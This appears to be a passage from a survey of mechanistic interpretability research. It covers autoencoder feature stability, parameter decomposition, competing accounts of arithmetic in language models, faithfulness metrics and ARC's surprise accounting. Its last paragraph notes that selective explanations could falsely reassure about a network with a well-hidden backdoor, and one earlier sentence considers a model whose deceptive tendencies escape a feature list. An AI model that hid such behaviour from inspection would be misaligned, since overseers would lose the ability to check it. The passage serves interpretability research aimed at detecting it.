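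Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears in other training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call features *stable* if they reappear in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if they reappear in at most 5%. The table compares some types of autoencoder with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU learns a cutoff for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it.

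| Type | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU autoencoder was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. Greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction, though. JumpReLU explained as much variance as the last TopK autoencoder, with a third as many unstable features. More training helped, but even after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable.

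Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so for a fair comparison they removed four times as many unstable features. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage than removing the stable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token. A change of seed may therefore matter less to a researcher who studies only the most influential features than the 30% figure suggests. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

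### How a plane can be fixed while its axes are not

Suppose that some activations always lie in one plane, spread evenly around a circle. An autoencoder can reconstruct these activations only if its directions cover the plane, so every successful run will find the plane. But one run might use directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might use 60°, 180° and 300°. The point at 0° then takes one direction from the first dictionary but two from the second (60° and 300°), and the reverse is true for the point at 60°.

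The two dictionaries do equally well on the training objective over the whole circle, because rotating an evenly filled circle by 60° doesn't change it. The random seed therefore determines which one training finds. The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual rule the two runs have no features in common. If the points lay only at 0°, 120° and 240°, the first dictionary would need one latent per point and the second would need two, so the sparsity penalty would favor the first.

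Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on 32-dimensional artificial data generated from 100 known directions, twenty of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other eighty almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Since those twenty directions also generated the data, a feature that changes with the random seed may still reflect real structure.

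In GPT-2, too, the unstable features of different runs occupied similar regions. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. However, these regions are much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the full space. Even a random subspace of that size would capture 60% of the squared length of a typical vector, so the shared regions narrow down the features only loosely. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that some unstable features may have other causes.

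### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. This plan relies on what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*, that all of a model's computation consists of operations on directions and that each direction has a meaning people can understand. Researchers have good evidence for a weaker claim, that models represent many properties as directions, but collecting more examples cannot rule out computation that works differently.

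One objection is that the world doesn't come divided into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one feature or a combination of breeds, and a larger dictionary can always split it further. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one latent for each training example, which would reconstruct the data perfectly without explaining anything. Other features might have a clear role but no meaning in terms of the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and we would struggle to interpret the counter by looking at which inputs activate it.

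A second objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. If a chess player had to look up every rule before applying it, they would also need a rule for looking up rules, and so on without end. At some point, the player must follow a rule without looking it up. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, in which case no single internal state represents the reason. If a model's goals or tendency to deceive worked like this, a complete list of its features could leave them out.

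This is a good argument against relying on a list for a guarantee, but it only shows that such knowledge is possible. A language model has a fixed number of layers for each token, and it is unclear how much of what it does resembles a long search. Finding a feature also leaves much to explain. For example, we would have to study the computation that produces a feature for Arabic text to learn whether the feature depends only on the alphabet or also on grammar.

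The best argument that features are real units is that many of them recur and matter. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, although their automatic descriptions could still score well. The stable features of the trained model therefore reflect something it learned. A defender can also attribute the unstable features to the autoencoder, since the artificial data show that it can produce them.

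However, a feature can recur across runs without being basic. In the example of coloured shapes, every run with room for nine latents could find "blue square", even though the network represents colour and shape separately. The evidence supports treating many directions as real parts of the model, but it doesn't show that the list is complete or has a natural level of detail. A clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis would be a mechanism that does an identifiable job but can't be described as operations on directions. Curved representations, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, already count against the version in which every feature is a single direction.

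### Splitting the weights

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that dictionaries of activations may reveal more about the structure of the data than about the computation, because they describe each layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer works. *Parameter decomposition* instead writes the weights as a sum of components. *Making Sense of Parameter Space Decomposition* compares each mechanism to a "little neural network" that does part of the calculation.

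For example, a layer that copies two numbers has the weight matrix

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1],

where a semicolon starts a new row. We can also split it as

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½].

For the input (1, 0), the second component of the first split outputs zero, so we could remove it without changing the result, but both components of the second split are necessary. If most inputs have only one nonzero entry, the first split describes them with fewer components. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, neither split is better, which is the same ambiguity as before.

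*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the k components with the largest effects, and trains them to reproduce the output of the whole network. A penalty discourages components that spread over more layers, or more directions within a layer, than necessary. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach easier to scale and less sensitive to its settings, and recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately.

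The stochastic method builds its components from matrices of the form uvᵀ, each of which maps the part of the input along one direction v to an output along one direction u. A second network predicts how important each matrix is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each matrix by a random number between g and 1 and requires the original network's output to stay nearly the same. The output must therefore barely change when any combination of the matrices with g = 0 is removed, completely or partly. A test that only removed all of these matrices together could miss effects that cancel, as the effects of the two hidden neurons in the XOR network do on the input (1, 1).

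Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the combinations of removals that do the most damage, and applied the method to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 components they allowed for, the result used 9,972, with about 205 used at each token. With random partial removals, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after only 27% of its training. A longer search could still find removals of supposedly unimportant components that completely changed the output.

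*Attention heads* are the parallel units that move information between tokens, and by the usual analysis, one head in this model's second layer mainly attends to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention to recent tokens depended largely on a single pair of components whose weights were spread over several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other components of the same kind had little effect. The new description therefore treats the behaviour as a single interaction between components, rather than as the function of one head with smaller contributions from others.

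### Whether weight components are more stable

Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, and their method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components each time. They compared it with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of latents the transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size. Weight components avoid this growth because training keeps switching unimportant ones partly back on. If a method replaced one component with ten specialized copies and treated nine as unimportant on each input, switching those nine back on would make the output far too large.

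In an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, one participant argues that a network can't have more separate circuits than weights, even though a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. This limit would be high, since a single 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights.

The result was less encouraging when Bushnaq and colleagues changed the seed. For each direction from one run, they found the most similar direction in another run, then averaged the similarities.

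| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoders trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
| Directions that weight components read | 0.52 |
| Directions that weight components write | 0.48 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Weight components before training | 0.13 |

Weight components are more stable than transcoders when the dictionary size changes, but less stable than the usual kind of transcoder when only the seed changes. The inconsistency between seeds may come from training on the final output rather than from splitting the weights, because transcoders trained that way were just as inconsistent. Training to match each layer's output constrains the parts much more tightly. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is one correct decomposition and suggest that a network may have many equally faithful ones.

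The low similarity also weakens some of their evidence that components don't split. Only 2.7% of the components in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for transcoders of two sizes. But a match required a similarity above 0.5, and if many components have no match at all, few can have more than one. The steady number of components in use is better evidence that components don't split.

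The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tested this claim on one weight matrix from Gemma-2-2B in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). They asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated a component and one that came from another component. For components found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it was right 20% of the time, no better than chance.

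Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% on the same test. It ties each weight component to a feature in the activations and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix. Adding only the requirement to reproduce the matrix's output also improved the earlier method's results, so its original training signal was probably part of the problem. Cao and colleagues compared the earlier method with their own on only one matrix, so it is still unclear how well the earlier method could work at this size.

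These scores measure how easy the components are to interpret, but a different seed could still produce different components. Cao and colleagues choose the active components with a BatchTopK encoder, which fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch. When Gerasimov and colleagues tested BatchTopK autoencoders on GPT-2, 9.7% of the features were unstable, almost the same as for ordinary TopK. Tying weights to features may therefore make the weights easier to interpret but also make them depend on the seed, as the features do.

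## Language-model behaviours described in more than one way

Researchers look for features and weight components to explain behaviour. For a few behaviours, different groups have published explanations built from different parts. Addition is the best-documented case. One account describes it in terms of neurons, another rotations and a third features.

### Adding with many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave problems such as "226 − 68 =" to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. To find the components that matter, they ran interchange interventions between pairs of problems, one component at a time, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where blocks of neurons in the middle and late layers then produce the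 answer. When the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit at its average value, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the right answer's score.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for good performance. Many of them follow simple rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call *heuristics*. One neuron is most active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. Other neurons respond to a property of one number, such as whether it is even. Several weak rules can together single out an answer. If one favours answers between 150 and 180, another favours those between 140 and 160, and a third favours those ending in 8, only 158 fits all three.

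An automatic procedure compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems each type of rule should cover, and accepted a match if the overlap was above 0.6. It matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off all the neurons matched to one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero, even in the earliest version tested that was good at arithmetic.

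Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorize every answer nor follow a general algorithm. They acknowledge that people chose the types of rule, and a different list might have divided the neurons differently.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The activations also changed roughly linearly as the numbers grew.

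Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so they call the combination a generalized helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as in the *clock* algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the positions are:

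| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's position means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | Odd |
| 5 | 1/5 turn | 4/5 turn | 0 (a full turn) | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 turn | 9/10 turn | 5/10 turn (after a full turn) | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 turn | 59/100 turn | 95/100 turn | Last two digits are 95 |

The circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, but the straight-line part can.

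To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activation for its first number, a, with the fitted helix for another number, and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. At the best layer, the rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the other number's real activation. A fit using nine powers of a, from a to a⁹, gave only 3.09, and one using the nine directions in which the activations varied most gave 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it fits any data. But the nine directions did better than the helix when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has some structure that the helix leaves out.

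In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves and straight lines to the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about 75% of the performance the real inputs gave.

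Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. This step distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm in small networks, since both end with the position of the sum. The experiments are good evidence that GPT-J computes a helix for the sum, but weak evidence that it does so with the clock's multiplications. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock might be only one of several methods the models use.

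### Adding the rough size and the last digit

The third account describes addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. Its parts are features from a transcoder with 30 million latents, each of which can write to many later layers. For 36 + 59, the features form two main paths:

- A rough path has features for adding something near 57 and for adding about 36 to about 60, which lead to a feature for sums near 92.
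- A last-digit path has features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9, which lead to one for "6 + 9" and then to one for sums ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough path can therefore be off by almost 5 without changing the answer, and neither path has to carry a 1.

Interventions support this separation. Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact, and Haiku output 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a last digit of 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku output 91, so the features don't predict every detail.

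The "6 + 9" feature exists partly because of how neurons work. If a neuron's input is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A neuron that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The network therefore needs intermediate results, such as particular pairs of digits.

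The same feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for "9 + 9" changed the prediction to 1998. Researchers who used only prompts like "36 + 59 =" would have missed this role.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku gave yet another description, in which it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is correct, but it doesn't match the paths in the features.

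### Whether the three accounts conflict

Differences between models can't explain why the first two accounts disagree, because both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But much of the disagreement disappears once we consider what a neuron could do with a helix. For a sum s, take a wave of period 100 that peaks at 95, and apply a cutoff:

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 95)/100) − 0.59).

This is above zero when s is between about 80 and 110, so it looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules about ranges. It is also above zero for sums below 10 or above 180, but the straight-line part of the helix could rule those out. Similarly, a wave of period 10 gives a rule about the last digit, and one of period 2 gives a rule about odd and even numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted neurons' values before the nonlinearity, when they are smooth waves, whereas Nikankin and colleagues classified the values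 after it, when a cutoff has turned the waves into ranges.

Haiku's features are consistent with this description, since the rough path resembles the long period and the last-digit path resembles the short ones. But Haiku also has features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, which a few waves can't describe. The transcoder could have introduced some of the differences, because the features it learns depend on its size and random seed.

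The conclusions are harder to reconcile than the observations. Nikankin and colleagues say the models have no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they learn a mathematical one. They disagree partly about what counts as an algorithm. A rotation that works only approximately, and only for numbers short enough to be a single token, is less general than the method children learn. GPT-J's representation also changes abruptly at 100.

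We could settle more of the question by running GPT-J on 36 + 59 and turning the circles for the first number to their positions for 39, while leaving everything outside the helix unchanged. If the rule-following neurons take their information from the helix, they should all respond as they do to 39 + 59, and the answer should become 98. If some of them still respond as they do to 36, they must use information outside the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that removing the helix harmed addition about as much as removing the number's whole activation, so the first outcome seems more likely, at least for most of the neurons.

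Wrong answers would be another good test, because accounts that agree on correct answers could predict different mistakes. GPT-J gets 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong, but both groups ran their main patching experiments on problems that the models got right. Nikankin and colleagues began to test this by comparing the problems Llama 3 8B got right with those it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. The number of rules that apply to a problem therefore doesn't predict whether the model will solve it.

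### Counting characters before a line break

Some texts have line breaks that keep each line within a fixed width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict where the breaks go. If lines can have up to 60 characters and the current one has 54, a space and a five-letter word will fit, but a six-letter word won't. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to keep track of the line's length.

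*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes in two ways how one of Anthropic's models represents character counts. In terms of features, each latent in a family is active for a different range of counts. In terms of geometry, the counts lie along a curve in activation space, and the features divide the curve into pieces.

In a simplified example, the counts from 0 to 100 lie along half a circle of radius 1, at 1.8° per character. Suppose a dictionary has a feature direction for every tenth count. It represents 45 as 0.506 times the direction for 40 plus 0.506 times the direction for 50. The sparsity penalty is then 1.012λ, compared with λ if 45 had its own direction. The penalty therefore slightly favours adding features until every count has one, which lengthens the list of features but doesn't change the geometric description.

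The curve also explains why each feature responds to a limited range of counts. On the half circle, the input to a neuron whose input weights point in the direction for 40 is the cosine of the angle from that direction, which peaks at 40 and falls on both sides. If the counts lay along a straight line through the origin, the input to any neuron would only rise or only fall with the count, so a single cutoff could detect "more than 40" but not "about 40".

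An artificial activation could show whether the curve or the list of features is the better description. Swapping the activation for one count with that for another can't, because a real activation is both a point on the curve and a set of active features. Suppose we activate the features for 20 and 80 at half strength each. In the list of features, this represents two counts at once. On the half circle, the two directions add up to a vector of length 0.59 that points towards 50. A neuron that reads the direction for 50 would receive an input of 0.59, while neurons that read 20 or 80 would receive only 0.35. If the model then placed line breaks as if it had counted 50 characters, the curve would better describe what the later layers do.

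*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports a similar study of models with public weights. It also found features that respond most strongly at a particular position in the line and less on either side. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting, which is easy to miss because a feature for "about 40 characters into the line" can be active on almost any word. Critics of the strong feature hypothesis had expected this kind of difficulty with counters. The curve makes the features easier to understand because it relates each one to its neighbours.

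### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers *ablate* the rest of the network, which means replacing its activations with something uninformative. The result also depends on the replacement they choose. For example, a circuit in the XOR network might consist of h₁ alone. The full network outputs h₁ − 2h₂, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs.

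| Replacement for h₂ | Outputs on (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 75% |
| Its average, ¼ | −½, ½, ½, 1½ | 0% |
| Its value on a random input | Right, or wrong by 2 | 62.5% on average |

If we count every output of at least ½ as "true", the average scores as well as zero. The same circuit can therefore score 0%, 62.5% or 75%, and some of this difference depends on how we read the output.

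*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices that define an ablation:

- The units can be attention heads, neurons or features, among others.
- Researchers can ablate whole units, single connections between them or longer paths.
- The replacement can be zero, an average, noise or the activation on another input.
- The replacement can apply to all tokens or only to some.
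- Researchers can disrupt a normal run or restore parts of a disrupted one.
- They can ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

The options listed in the paper allow 384 combinations, although not all would make sense. Choices differed between earlier studies, and sometimes within one study. For example, the researchers who found the circuit for indirect object identification searched for it by ablating paths but evaluated it by ablating whole attention heads. Faithfulness scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when they are all percentages.

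### Different circuits for the same task

A circuit also depends on the inputs that researchers use to find it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only how common the words were in a copying task. The model sees a meaningless sequence of five words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition with words from all four. They then applied the method of Conmy and colleagues, which removes connections one at a time, to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Three runs for each condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

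The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but in the largest model most of the difference had nothing to do with word frequency. Two circuits from different frequency bands shared only 37% of the connections found in either, and two from the same band shared only 39%. A researcher with one circuit per band couldn't make the second comparison and might conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

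To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. Connections found for rare words thus helped almost as much with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that was missing when using only those shared by all five.

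Swapping activations between bands led to the same conclusion. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two inputs came from the same band. The method could also detect real differences. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use either of two rules depending on a cue, the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

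Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute one apparent sign of specialization to circuit size. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words also had more connections. A second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, supports this explanation. In that task, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the difference in accuracy was reversed in four of the five models.

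They also argue that the small advantage on a circuit's own band comes from the ablation method, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced activations with zero. This evidence is weaker, since zero ablation left the three largest models close to 0% accuracy, where no advantage could appear. When they replaced activations with averages instead, the advantage in these models rose to between 5 and 7 points but was not statistically significant. The data are stronger evidence against large differences between bands than against small ones.

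The choice of ablation affected faithfulness much more. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search discarded. When the circuit was defined as the connections shared by all conditions, this rule gave the largest model an accuracy of about 97%. Keeping only the shared connections gave about 12%, so they were not sufficient for the task, even though the components they connect almost were.

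Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in tiny networks, and these results extend that finding to language models while making it less worrying. The lists of connections differed from run to run, but a coarser description in terms of attention heads and their roles stayed much the same. Some heads attend to the previous token, and others use this information to find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it. Most of the heads with these roles belonged to the shared part of the circuits. For this task, describing heads and their roles identifies the mechanism better than listing individual connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether features inside the heads differ between bands.

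### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a network to suit a description, instead of looking for a better description of an existing network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights have to be zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so computation is less able to spread over shared neurons. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits they found were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with a similar loss on the training text. Ablating the sparse models' circuits severely damaged performance, which shows that the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

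*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. In a dense model, one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. The researchers tested a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M, which is also dense. They could individually explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the dense ones.

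Sparsity makes the models less capable, and the paper describes them as retaining only some ability to model language. The 16-fold reduction doesn't reflect this, because it comes from comparing models with a similar loss, without counting any extra size or training the sparse model needed to reach that loss. The figure also applies to simple tasks, and more accurate circuits needed more connections.

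A small circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that a dense model uses the same mechanism. A change to training can change the computation as well as how easy it is to describe, as with the toy networks whose solutions depended on the penalty for errors. The OpenAI researchers therefore also trained sparse models together with *bridges*, which are linear maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. They trained them so that a network combining layers from both models would still predict text well.

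This ties the sparse model to the dense one much more closely than similar outputs alone would. But a bridge is also a kind of alignment map, and even linear maps can learn part of a task or activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A stricter test is to change one feature in the sparse model, carry the change across the bridge, and check whether the dense model responds as the sparse circuit predicts, including on kinds of text that the bridge was not trained on.

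## Measures for choosing between descriptions

Researchers have described how language models add in terms of neurons that follow simple rules, rotations of a helix, and paths of features, and each description explains part of the process. We can't choose between these accounts by faithfulness alone, because a complete list of the weights is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that also penalize complexity, and a test that compares two networks without describing either. All of these measures depend on choices the researcher makes first, such as which code or set of interventions to use, and the wrong choices can give a poor explanation a good score.

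### Description length

The *description length* of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state it, plus the bits needed to correct whatever it gets wrong:

total bits = bits for the description + bits for what it leaves unexplained.

The principle of *minimum description length*, from statistics, favours the model that minimises the sum of two lengths: that of the model's description and that of the data when encoded using the model. A very detailed description makes the first length large, and a vague one makes the second large.

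Suppose a network answers yes or no to each of 1,024 possible inputs. Description A is a rule that takes 50 bits to write down but is wrong on 32 inputs. Description B is a rule that takes 275 bits and is always right. We can correct A by listing the inputs it gets wrong. Each one takes 10 bits to list, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If we can accept a few errors, we don't have to correct them all.

| Errors we accept | Total for A | Total for B |
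|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 + 320 = 370 | 275 |
| 5 | 50 + 270 = 320 | 275 |
| 15 | 50 + 170 = 220 | 275 |
| 32 | 50 | 275 |

The ranking of the two descriptions reverses at 10 errors, or about 1% of the inputs. B is better for someone who needs the exact function, and A is better if a good approximation is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. They add that we also have to choose how to measure precision. The table counts all errors equally, which would be a mistake if A failed on the 32 inputs where a wrong answer does the most harm.

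The winner also depends on the code. Listing the 32 errors wastes bits because the list also records their order, which we don't need. There are about 2²⁰² ways to choose 32 inputs out of 1,024, so 202 bits are enough to specify the set. A's total with every error corrected then falls from 370 to 252 bits, and A beats B at every level of accuracy, though the network and the rules haven't changed. A researcher could also shorten a favourite explanation by choosing a language that already has a name for it. The invariance theorem limits this advantage to a constant, but the constant may be larger than an explanation this short.

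Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied description length to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). A sparsity penalty tends to favour very large dictionaries with very few active latents. Description length counteracts this because specifying which latent is active takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. When they trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, the best latents by this measure represented line segments, rather than whole memorized digits or tiny fragments.

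In the example of coloured shapes from Leask and colleagues, which description scores better on this kind of measure depends on the number of inputs. The sparsity penalty favoured nine latents, one for each combination, over six latents for the three colours and three shapes. It takes 3.17 bits to pick one latent out of nine and 3.91 bits to pick two out of six, so using nine latents takes 0.74 fewer bits per input. But it also means describing three more directions, which adds 18,432 bits if each direction consists of 768 numbers of 8 bits. The nine latents therefore give the shorter total only when there are more than about 25,000 inputs.

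A code that takes into account that every input has exactly one colour and one shape reverses this result. Picking one of three colours and one of three shapes then also takes 3.17 bits, and the six latents give the shorter description for any number of inputs. The bit count only favours the properties that the network represents if the code already allows for their structure.

A short description may also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original file. They regard explanations as the kind of compression that helps people understand something, but counting bits doesn't show whether a compression does that.

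### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which proposed the no-coincidence conjecture, also wants to score explanations that fall short of proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces a score for how surprising a behaviour remains once we have an explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

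An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing on heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The surprise of an explanation counts its free parameters, meaning the things in it that had to work out for no apparent reason.

ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with eight input bits. Its top and bottom halves are each a tree of seven AND and OR gates that reads all eight bits. Some connections have a NOT, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs.

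| What we have noticed | Explanation | Behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so 256 "true" outputs have a surprise of 256 bits. An OR of two random bits is true three quarters of the time, so once we notice that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify, the surprise of each "true" falls to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

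Next, we can compare each connection in the top half with the corresponding one in the bottom half. For the eight pairs that come directly from the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT. For the other seven pairs, either both have one or neither does. Recording this for all 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. If we assume the gates are random, the correlation between corresponding connections is −1 at the inputs and shrinks by half with each layer, so it is −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are false falls from 25% to about 21.9%, which makes each "true" slightly less surprising.

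Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Noting this for seven pairs takes 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (p AND q) is the same as (NOT p) OR (NOT q), so the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of them must therefore be true, so no surprise remains.

ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If they match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. Here, the designer chose the top half at random and made the bottom half its negation. This fixed seven gates, 15 places for a NOT and the final OR, which makes 23 two-way choices. For a trained network, it would be much harder to count the bits of optimization that went into a particular behaviour.

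The pattern of NOTs lowered the total by only 0.08 bits, even though the complete explanation depends on it. This could be a problem for ARC's plan to find explanations automatically by gradually adjusting their parameters to reduce surprise. A search that kept only clear improvements might discard the pattern before reaching the complete explanation.

Surprise accounting allows explanations that are not proofs. A compact proof has to allow for the worst way a network's parts could interact. ARC's *heuristic explanations* instead treat parts as unrelated until someone points out a relation, much as we might estimate without proof that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. ARC reports that a heuristic explanation of the transformer from the work on compact proofs gave estimates much closer to the transformer's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

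This flexibility makes it easier to mislead people by leaving things out. ARC gives the example of an early curve detector in InceptionV1 that feeds a later one. We normally assume that no "anti-curve detector" cancels its effect, and a heuristic explanation can rest on the same assumption. But someone who pointed out only the structures that favour good behaviour would get a reassuring estimate, and so would anyone inspecting a network with a well-hidden backdoor. ARC expects that it will need to develop explanations alongside training, partly to account for backdoors.

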